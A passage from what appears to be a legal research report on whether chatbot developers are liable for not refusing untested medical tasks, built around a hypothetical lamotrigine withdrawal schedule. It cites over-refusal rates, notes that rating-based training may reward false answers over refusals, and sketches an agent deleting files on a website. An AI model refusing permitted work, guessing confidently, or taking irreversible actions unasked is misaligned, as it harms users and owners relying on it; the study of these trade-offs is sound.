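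MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These results give a chatbot company only limited support for arguing that refusing medical questions deprives people of advice better than a doctor's. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they might normally consult, and the study did not measure treatment or recovery. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The benchmark covers diagnosis, so a high score would not validate a schedule for coming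 off lamotrigine.

The system asks questions, which is still relevant to the lamotrigine case because the chatbot's main failure there was not asking about valproate. In a simulated case, the answer is available when the system asks, but a real patient may not know it or may not think it matters. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with those of physicians.

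### The public using a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read invented scenarios about a health problem at home, then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

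| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using models | About as often as people using models |

The models' advantage disappeared in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, largely because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

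Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

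Good performance alone therefore does not establish that a model is safe to use, and the usual substitutes for testing on people did not reveal the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on the ten scenarios did not correspond to those of real people.

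The control group is also the best available stand-in for people whom a chatbot has refused. Most of its members used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using a model. On this evidence, turning people away from these models would have done them little harm on average, which favors a plaintiff who proposes refusal. However, more than half of all participants chose the wrong level of care, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, so sending people to a search engine does not make them safe.

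The study's use in court is limited because the participants were not ill and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. The results are still good evidence about a chatbot sold that year. Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer would have to show with real users that this closes the gap.

### What each kind of study can prove

Trials with real patients come closer to measuring harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where researchers randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

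Reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the model among 4,693 patients. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. The officers could also reject bad advice, a safeguard the woman with epilepsy did not have.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases, as in Microsoft AI's study | What a system can do when the facts are available | Whether patients supply the facts and follow the advice |
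| Randomized trial with invented illnesses, as in Bean and colleagues' | Whether access to a model changes people's decisions | What people do when they are ill, and whether they recover |
| Randomized trial with patients, as in Kenya | Whether access to a model changes health | Rare injuries, and use without a clinician |
| Records of real use, such as a company's chat logs | What people ask, and what the chatbot tells them | What would have happened after a different reply |

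The Public's Radio reported that an AI model diagnosed patients better than emergency doctors did in one test (*In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*). But the researchers used only text, whereas a doctor can also see and hear the patient.

Chat logs are probably the best evidence of how often a danger arises, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot has them. They rarely record what a user did after closing the app. The company could find out by randomly varying how its chatbot declines a request and asking users a week later what they did.

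### How people react to a refusal

People dislike refusals more than answers they suspect are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared replies. Some replies were correct and others false, and most people also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

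Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They did notice the difference in quality, rating false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

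This gives developers a reason to build chatbots that guess. Nahar and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a model on users' ratings may reward false answers over refusals, much as most benchmarks do.

The experiment gives little support to the argument that refusals would drive a company's customers away. Participants' overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly between the versions that refused and the one that never did. The exception was people with a strong desire for definite answers, who preferred the version without refusals. They were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones, so false answers may be most likely to mislead the users who most want an answer. But participants had no personal stake in the questions, and a single session is too short to show whether they would have stopped using the system.

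*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) offers some evidence of what people do after a refusal, which Nahar and colleagues did not study. It draws on interviews about mental health conversations with chatbots. Some users came to accept the refusal as a machine "trying to be safe". One switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, and others stopped using chatbots for support. The interviews show that these reactions occur, but not how common they are. The refusals also concerned users' safety, and people may react differently when a chatbot explains that nobody has tested it on their kind of question.

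Neither study counted how many users, after a refusal, saw a professional, searched the web, rephrased the request or gave up. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how much harm a refusal prevents. The user who switched to Gemini shows why this is a problem for a plaintiff. A refusal by one chatbot protects a user only if the next one also refuses or gives a better answer.

### How often models refuse good requests

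Published rates of over-refusal vary too widely to support a general figure. Nahar and colleagues cite two tests of older models. In one, a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. In the other, Qwen2-VL fully refused 23% of harmless requests.

The first figure relates more closely to the limits of a system's competence, but it comes from factual questions rather than requests for personal advice. The second reflects excessive caution about harmful content, which a developer could reduce without changing how the system handles tasks it may do badly.

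The Arctic science test showed that newer models differ just as much. None of these tests used patients' questions, so a jury could not use them to determine how many useful medical answers a particular refusal mechanism would block.

### Whether warnings can replace refusals

A company will often argue that a warning protects users while still giving them the answer. Some warnings do change behavior. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time when it began "I would answer it's", and 92% of the time when it began "I'm entirely sure it's".

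A hedge that strong has nearly the same benefits and drawbacks as a refusal. In the earlier medication example, the chatbot answered 2,000 questions with low confidence and got 420 of them wrong. If users relied on hedged answers 4% of the time instead of 68%, they would follow 17 wrong answers instead of 286. They would also follow only 63 of the 1,580 right answers, down from 1,074. Unlike a bare refusal, the hedge does leave the user with an answer to show a pharmacist or doctor.

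Weaker or more complicated warnings may not help. According to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, earlier researchers found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". Their own experiment asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. A control group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

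- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own conclusions, but did not make them agree with the model more.
- A score for each step of the reasoning also lowered their confidence, and they did fewer web searches and checked fewer links.
- Shading on individual words made people agree with the model more often.

No version reliably improved accuracy, though this may be partly because the questions were difficult. People also checked less, which is the most worrying result because a company that relies on warnings counts on users to check. They may have treated the scores as a check already done for them.

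Chatbots have also largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models in early 2025 on 500 common patient questions, each asked three times. Statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one model released in 2022, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

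Across all years, 2.5% of answers to questions about drug safety and interactions included a disclaimer, the lowest rate of the five categories. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in only 0.3% of its answers to these questions, so requests like the lamotrigine one rarely got a disclaimer even then. This weakens a company's claim that it relied on warnings instead of refusals, unless it can show that its own chatbot gave a warning.

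The decline is slightly less stark than it looks. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, which would be more useful to the woman with epilepsy than a reminder that she is talking to software. They also accessed the models through developers' interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice, displayed in an app, that the chatbot can make mistakes.

A warning looks like a reasonable substitute for refusal where errors are minor or easy to check. It is a poor substitute for a drug withdrawal schedule, because the user has no simple way to check the doses and a week of wrong ones could put her in the hospital. A company that wants to rely on a warning should test its exact wording on users, especially in states where courts prefer a safer design to a warning.

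### Who bears the costs

Refusals do a little harm to many people, while wrong answers can do severe harm to a few. The harm from a refusal depends on what other help a person can get. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* thought that if mental health care were affordable, "people wouldn't turn to AI". That is a single opinion, but people who can't afford care are likely to be the users whom refusals harm most.

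Suppose the woman with epilepsy can see her neurologist next week. A refusal delays her by a few days, and if the chatbot gives a wrong answer instead, the neurologist may catch it before she changes her dose. If she has no doctor and cannot afford one, a refusal may leave her with no guidance. A wrong schedule is also more dangerous to her, because nobody is monitoring her or will notice that she takes valproate. Poor access to care therefore increases the harm from both refusals and wrong answers, and we cannot tell from access alone which harm is larger.

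It does make the form of the refusal more important. The chatbot could decline to write the schedule but warn her not to stop suddenly, explain what a doctor would need to know, and help her find a low-cost clinic. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), people generally prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested that chatbots check in afterward, and clinicians wanted them to connect people at risk directly with human help. If a plaintiff argues that the chatbot should have refused in this way, the company has a weaker argument that refusing would have abandoned patients.

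None of these experiments tested legal advice, where the same conflict arises. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other way to learn how to respond to an eviction notice, but could lose the home if the system gets the deadline wrong. Strict product liability would probably not cover that loss.

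## Statutes and regulations that set limits on use

Legislators and regulators have sometimes weighed lost usefulness against prevented harm and ruled that a product must not work outside certain limits. Such a rule is evidence that the limit was feasible and that lawmakers thought preventing the harm justified the lost usefulness. The evidence is weaker for chatbots if the rule covers a very different product or restricts something other than untested tasks.

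### Cars that must stay within their domain

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in place of the driver. According to a copy published by MarkLines, drivers can activate these systems only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect on January 22, 2021.

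The regulators first capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph), then raised the cap to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* had suggested. A chatbot developer could similarly allow more medical tasks as test results come in. But even a boundary based on roads needs interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 a carmakers' association was still asking for clearer requirements for systems that drivers can activate in several territories.

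Card Sound Road would have failed both of the regulation's conditions for roads. But Tesla sold Autopilot as driver assistance, which the UN regulates separately. The rules for those systems, published on EUR-Lex, use defined "system operational boundaries" to limit when the assistance is available. They also account for the possibility that a system may not recognize every condition, and they leave the driver responsible. Each side in *Benavides* could have used parts of these rules to support its case, although the United States has not joined the agreement behind these regulations.

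California has a closer equivalent to a competence-boundary refusal. Under permit rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a manufacturer that wants to deploy autonomous cars must identify the cars' operational design domain and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The rules do not cover driver assistance such as Autopilot, so California required a hard limit only where no human was supposed to be watching the road. A chatbot company could argue that its users are more like drivers because they read each answer before acting on it, but the comparison is poor when most patients cannot see the errors in a withdrawal schedule.

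### Why intended use fits general models badly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention from the maker's claims and from the product's design and distribution. Before selling a riskier device, the maker must submit evidence about its stated use. The uses the FDA has cleared therefore come close to a list of validated tasks.

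Congress treats software for doctors more leniently than software for patients. In 2016 it exempted some programs that support a health professional's decisions from FDA device regulation, if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. It made no matching exemption for patients' software. A company that sold patients an app that writes schedules for lamotrigine withdrawal would probably need the FDA's permission. A general-purpose chatbot can write the same schedule without that permission, as long as its developer doesn't promote it for medical purposes.

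A developer can therefore stay outside device law largely by describing its product modestly, but it could still face a product liability claim, which depends on foreseeable use. If the FDA instead treated every chatbot that can discuss illness as a device, it would have to review an open-ended list of uses for a model that the developer may replace within months. When the agency's advisers discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, it had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health.

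The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies many systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks, test accuracy and state the system's limits. A chatbot that writes a drug withdrawal schedule would normally be high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device, which also depends on what its manufacturer intended.

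The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, mostly about documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, severe risks to society. None requires a model to refuse tasks it hasn't been tested on. But a developer that hides its model's limitations from companies building on it might face a presumption that the product is defective, according to *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

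The EU has also postponed the most demanding rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that providers in eight high-risk categories now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI took effect on August 2, 2026. For now, the Act entitles a European who asks a chatbot about medication to be told that it is an AI system, but doesn't entitle them to have it refuse the question.

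### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's new liability rules depend much less on what the developer intended. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It expressly includes software, even when a company supplies it for free. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day.

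The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) count AI systems as software, including those that run in the cloud. They also treat a substantial update as a new release, so such an update could bring a chatbot already in use under the new rules.

#### Is a chatbot's answer only information?

Information is not a product under the directive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Krone* that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product (Mantrov, *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*). Bertuzzi expected AI developers to try the same defense.

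The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) distinguishes text that an AI system composes from information that a platform passes on. If a platform displays someone's recipe for a horseradish poultice with a typo that changes eight minutes on the skin to eight hours, it has only passed on information. If the platform's AI system writes a recipe with the same error, the system's own functioning has caused the injury, and the developer can be liable. The same reasoning would apply to the lamotrigine schedule.

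The institute, an independent association that works on European law, also considers consumer chatbots products rather than services, mainly because users decide when to use them and what to type. These views are persuasive but tentative, because only the Court of Justice can settle how to distinguish software from a service.

#### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

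- the product's design, labeling and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- any ability to learn or acquire features after release
- the time when it left the manufacturer's control
- relevant safety requirements
- the needs of its intended users

Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration, and asking a chatbot about medication is at least as predictable. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning about the defect. This rule is stricter than comment l of the Third Restatement, under which the outcome depends on whether the company could reasonably have removed the risk.

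Article 7 does not require the injured person to propose a reasonable alternative design. According to the European Law Institute, courts could read it to mean that a product is defective whenever it poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. The institute urges caution, because software errors are common and the directive does not guarantee absolute safety. It is also unsettled whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a claimant could not win just by pointing to a rival chatbot that refuses.

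A European claimant therefore doesn't have to design the refusal mechanism, but she still has to convince a court that the public is entitled to expect one.

#### Easier proof

Suppose the woman with epilepsy lived in Germany. Once she showed that her claim was plausible, she could ask the court to order the developer to disclose its tests of withdrawal schedules. The court would presume a defect if the developer failed to disclose relevant evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused her injury.

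If the technology made proof excessively difficult, she would also have to show only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely, and would not have to explain how the model works. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions. If it had never tested withdrawal schedules, it would have no results to withhold, so the presumption for withheld evidence might not apply. Her lawyers could still argue that people are entitled to expect such tests before a chatbot writes them a dosing schedule.

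A court also presumes causation when a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. A seizure is a typical result of stopping an anti-seizure drug too fast, so the presumption could fill the gap in her evidence about how quickly the drug was withdrawn. The European Law Institute nevertheless expects causation to be difficult to prove where the software's output only prompted a person to act.

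Like strict liability in the United States, the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Companies cannot exclude liability through their terms of use, but courts may reduce an award if the injured person was at fault.

#### Which countries have adopted it

Each EU member state had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts ready. Germany published its law on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), bringing the total to at least four. As of December 4, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

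Most of the draft national laws let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). This defense would rarely help a developer whose chatbot wrote dangerous schedules, because doctors could have found the problem by reading a sample.

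A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### State laws on licensed professions

Several US states have restricted what AI may do in fields where people need a license:

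| Law | Main rule | What a chatbot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Nobody may offer the public therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Refuse to provide therapy |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Nobody may supply AI programmed to provide mental health care that would require a license, or claim that AI can provide it | Refuse, if its developer built it for such care |
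| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots must tell users that they are not talking to a human | Disclose |
| California, AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | Developers and deployers may not imply that a licensed person is giving the advice | Neither, but it must not make the false claim |

Illinois's law on AI in therapy comes closest to requiring a refusal and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, and the law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. These exceptions make it hard to tell when a general-purpose chatbot violates the law. For example, a user who describes a bad week and asks for advice might be seeking therapy, self-help or company.

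The Illinois law is good evidence that legislators will accept the loss of some useful answers to prevent harm. But it offers little support for a duty based on validated competence because, like the lawsuits over unlicensed practice, it relies on a license instead of proof of ability. It would even permit an untested chatbot to plan someone's withdrawal from a drug.

California's law addresses deception, so a developer can comply by keeping its chatbot from calling itself a doctor while still letting it answer the same medical questions. Compliance is cheap and easy to check, which probably helps explain the law's appeal to legislators, but the law would not have changed the lamotrigine schedule.

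### Two proposals for AI product liability

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for unsafe designs, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. Its test for design defects is based on the Third Restatement's reasonable alternative design test. In June 2026, the European Law Institute listed the bill as pending in the Senate, along with a separate draft on AI liability.

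The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which *Garcia* left uncertain. It would not directly require refusals, but a developer might have to warn about a known risk, and a jury could find that refusal was the reasonable alternative the developer left out. The plaintiff would still have to show that a refusal mechanism would have worked.

The main objection to such a general standard is that developers could not tell in advance which answers it requires them to withhold. Small companies might withhold too many or leave the market. The objection is fair, but it applies almost as well to existing state law, because developers already face design-defect claims without knowing whether courts will accept them.

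#### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a more detailed law for states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would cover models that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause serious harm without human control. States would keep their own tests for defects, but courts would also have to consider how well people could control the model, what safety measures the developer maintained and how the developer tested the model before release.

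Several of these factors resemble a duty to refuse:

- "Domain boundaries" count for models that operate autonomously within limited domains. The woman's chatbot answered her directly, so this factor probably would not apply.
- "Refusal behaviors" count as safeguards against misuse. They concern harmful requests, which hers was not.
- Developers should document known limitations and the model's "intended operational envelope", in a form that companies building on it can use.
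- Developers should run safety tests in any high-risk field where they can foresee people using the model.

The last factor would help her most. If the developer knew that people asked about medication and had never tested the system's answers, a court would have to consider that omission. Developers would have to keep test records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

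The bill requires courts to consider boundaries, refusals and disclosures, but it does not make a failure to refuse a defect in itself. It also exempts any model a company designs and deploys for a single, well-defined task in a restricted setting, so a developer could avoid the law by building something much narrower than a chatbot.

The most serious objection is to the provision that treats a model's harmful outputs as part of the product. The provision would remove the distinction the judge drew in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas in its conversations, and would invite a First Amendment challenge. The bill also doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a jury could fault a developer for weak information security in a case about a wrong dose. A narrower bill could keep the testing and record-keeping rules and leave out the provision on outputs.

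### What a violation or compliance proves

In states that follow section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A person harmed by an AI therapist that violated the Illinois law could try to use this rule instead of proposing an alternative design. The woman with epilepsy could not use it, because none of the state laws in the table covers withdrawal from anti-seizure drugs.

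Complying with a statute helps a company less than violating one hurts it. Under section 4, a jury may consider a product's compliance and still find the product defective, because legislators often set only a minimum. The weight of compliance also depends on the statute's purpose. If a chatbot never claims to be a doctor, its developer has complied with AB 489, but that is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot should have written the schedule.

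Some states treat compliance more generously. Texas, for instance, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the harm, although the plaintiff can rebut the presumption. No federal standard governs how accurately a general-purpose chatbot must answer medical questions, so its developer cannot rely on this presumption when an answer is wrong.

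Federal approval of a medical device can give its manufacturer much stronger protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most rigorous form of review blocks most state-law claims that the device's design was unsafe. The lighter review that most devices receive generally does not block these claims. To gain the stronger protection, a chatbot developer would have to choose a specific medical use and submit evidence for it. Choosing that use would also set a boundary, which a general-purpose model lacks.

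In the EU, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Compliance is a complete defense only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A developer could use that defense for a chatbot's failure to refuse only if a law required the chatbot to answer.

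## The risk-utility test applied to a missing refusal

A jury applying the risk-utility test to the lamotrigine schedule would compare the chatbot with a specific safer version of it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes California's model jury instruction for this comparison, which lists much the same factors as *Barker*.

Suppose the company released the chatbot in January 2025 and the woman asked for her schedule that spring. The company could easily have foreseen the risk, because the drug's label advises against stopping abruptly and people commonly ask chatbots about medication.

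The risk is harder to quantify. In the medication example, 100 of the questions with high confidence scores asked for withdrawal schedules, and the chatbot got 40 of them wrong. If one wrong schedule in 20 leads to a seizure that does $50,000 of harm, a wrong schedule does $2,500 of harm on average. If a right schedule saves the user a $200 doctor's visit, the ratio of harm to benefit (*L*/*b*) is 12.5. Experts for each side would dispute these invented figures, but the figures are enough to compare three designs.

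### Three safer designs

#### A rule against withdrawal schedules

The company could have barred the chatbot from writing personal schedules for stopping a prescription drug. This was feasible in January 2025, because chatbots already refused requests about weapons. A second model could enforce the rule by checking each request. At the price Shopify's researchers estimated in 2026 for similar checks, checking the example's 10,000 questions would cost about $90. Even ten times that price would hardly affect the result.

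Suppose the checker blocks 90 of the 100 schedule requests, including 36 of the 40 that the chatbot would have got wrong. It also blocks 154 right answers, 54 to schedule requests and 100 to harmless questions. Preventing the 36 wrong schedules avoids $90,000 of harm, while losing the 154 right answers costs users $30,800. The rule is worthwhile on these figures, and would be whenever a wrong schedule does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as losing a right answer.

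The main new danger is that some people who are refused will stop their drug suddenly. If the 90 people who wanted schedules suffered an average of $800 of harm after the refusal, the rule would cost another $72,000 and do more harm than good. The break-even point is about $657 per person. Researchers have barely studied what people do after a refusal, so neither side could easily prove that the harm was above or below this amount. That lack of evidence would hurt the company in California, where it has to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its dangers, and the woman in states that put the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

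The rule would probably have stopped an outright request for a schedule, but it might have missed a request to halve a number every week.

#### A confidence threshold

The company could instead have made the chatbot refuse whenever its confidence score was low. Several methods for this existed by 2023. Generating ten extra answers to compare with the first would take roughly eleven times as much computing per question, though using token probabilities would take much less.

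Refusing the low-scoring questions in the medication example is worthwhile if *L* exceeds 3.8*b*. But all 100 schedules had high scores, so refusing low-scoring questions would not have stopped any of them. The design could therefore pass the risk-utility test without helping the woman, because its absence did not cause her injury.

The developer could set a stricter threshold for schedules. By Chow's rule, a ratio of 12.5 means the chatbot should write a schedule only if it is more than 93% likely to be right. It gets 60% of them right, so an accurate score would have blocked them. However, the developer would have to test schedules separately from other medication questions to discover that the scores were too high.

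#### A few safe facts and a referral

In the third design, the chatbot declines to write the schedule but tells the woman not to stop suddenly. It explains that other drugs, such as valproate, affect how fast she can safely stop, and that her prescriber needs to set the doses. This design needs the same checker as the rule against schedules, plus a written reply, so it was just as feasible and would cost about the same.

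Suppose the facts are worth $100 to a user, half as much as a right answer. The 154 people who lose a right answer are $15,400 worse off in total, while the 36 who would have received a wrong schedule gain $3,600 in useful information. Suppose also that the warning reduces the average harm after a refusal from $800 to $200.

| | Rule against schedules | Confidence threshold | Safe facts and a referral |
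|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong schedules prevented | 36 of 40 | None | 36 of 40 |
| Harm prevented | $90,000 | None from schedules | $90,000 |
| Lost usefulness | $30,800 | 1,580 right answers to other questions | $11,800 |
| Harm after refusals | $72,000 | Unknown | $18,000 |
| Extra computing | About $90 | Up to about eleven times as much per question | About $90 |
| Net result for schedules | Loss of about $12,900 | No change | Gain of about $60,100 |

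The woman's lawyers should propose the referral, since it passes the risk-utility test even if refusals are fairly dangerous. A user may still try to work out the doses from the facts the chatbot gives with it, so the chatbot should leave out details such as the label's advice to cut the dose by about half each week.

#### Would she have avoided the seizure?

The woman would still have to show that the missing safeguard caused her seizure. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when strict proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In warning cases, for example, some courts presume that the plaintiff would have heeded an adequate warning. Judge Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that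 the act caused it.

That reasoning fits her case well, because refusing is meant to prevent seizures from badly planned withdrawal. But Ramakrishnan considers Calabresi's version especially favorable to plaintiffs, and a company could reply that many people have seizures even after a careful taper.

### Changing the facts

A wrong answer to an ordinary trivia question might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so Chow's rule requires only that the answer be more likely right than wrong. Nobody would have a physical injury to sue over.

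A question that sounds like trivia can still be dangerous to answer wrongly, though. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) mentions a person who ended up in the hospital after an AI system failed to identify a poisonous mushroom correctly. A court might still reject the claim on other grounds. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court dismissed product liability claims by people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. It regarded the book's contents as ideas and expression, although it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products. A chatbot that identifies the mushroom in a user's photograph seems closer to a chart, because it applies the information to a particular decision.

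If a neurologist asks for the schedule, the case for refusal is much weaker. She knows what other drugs her patient takes and can check the doses. If she catches four out of five errors, the rule against schedules prevents only $18,000 of harm, less than the $30,800 value of the lost answers. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that in medicine it may be enough for a manufacturer to warn the physician.

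He also describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must constantly override a system's warnings stop paying attention to the important ones. A company relying on doctors to catch errors should therefore test whether they do. It also shouldn't take a user's word that she is a doctor. A separate version for verified clinicians would keep the schedules available to them but not to patients.

The case for a safeguard is strongest when an agent is about to do something irreversible. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent decides to delete old files. Asking for permission first might cost the owner ten cents' worth of time. If losing the wrong files costs $100,000, asking is worthwhile when it prevents more than one such loss per million deletions. The agent only has to pause, so it remains almost as useful to the owner. But an owner who receives dozens of these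 requests a day may develop alert fatigue and approve them all without reading them.

### Negligence or product liability?

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, wants negligence to be the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. Product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it doesn't cover harm from a model that the company uses internally or fails to protect from theft. He also thinks it leads jurors to focus on the finished design when the problem may be how the company tested or monitored the model. In his view, training produces a model's parameters by automated trial and error, so they are "discovered rather than designed".

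Those gaps in coverage wouldn't affect the woman, because the company offered its chatbot to the public. The concern about design doesn't affect her much either, because Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's standing instructions are part of its design. A missing rule against schedules is a flaw in those instructions. Negligence fits better if her complaint is that the company never tested the chatbot's schedules, or that employees ignored conversations its software had flagged. But if she relied on negligence alone in California, she would lose the rule that makes the company justify its design.

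If the model had clearly malfunctioned, he would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of negligence. His examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide. A neat schedule that is wrong only because the user takes valproate is a less obvious malfunction, so the woman would probably still need an expert.

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, favors product liability combined with regulation before release. She argues that mass-marketed chatbots such as ChatGPT resemble products because everyone starts with the same system. A model that a law firm has adapted to its own work is more like a service. On this reasoning, the woman's chatbot is a product even though it wrote a reply just for her.

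The two scholars disagree most about whether liability encourages testing. Sharkey expects companies to test and monitor their products to avoid lawsuits, and gives the example of drug makers, who keep learning about risks after a drug goes on sale. Ramakrishnan fears that AI developers will avoid looking for problems, because their test records could show that they knew of a danger and expose them to punitive damages. Sharkey's example is less persuasive for chatbots because drug makers already have to test their products for the FDA, while AI developers, as Ramakrishnan notes, face no comparable regulation.

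A duty to refuse dangerous, untested tasks could reduce this problem, because a developer that skipped the tests would have to stop offering them. But the developer might still avoid further testing of tasks it already offers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could address this with extra damages against companies that fail to investigate harm or to hire independent evaluators.

### Treating the error as a malfunction or a manufacturing defect

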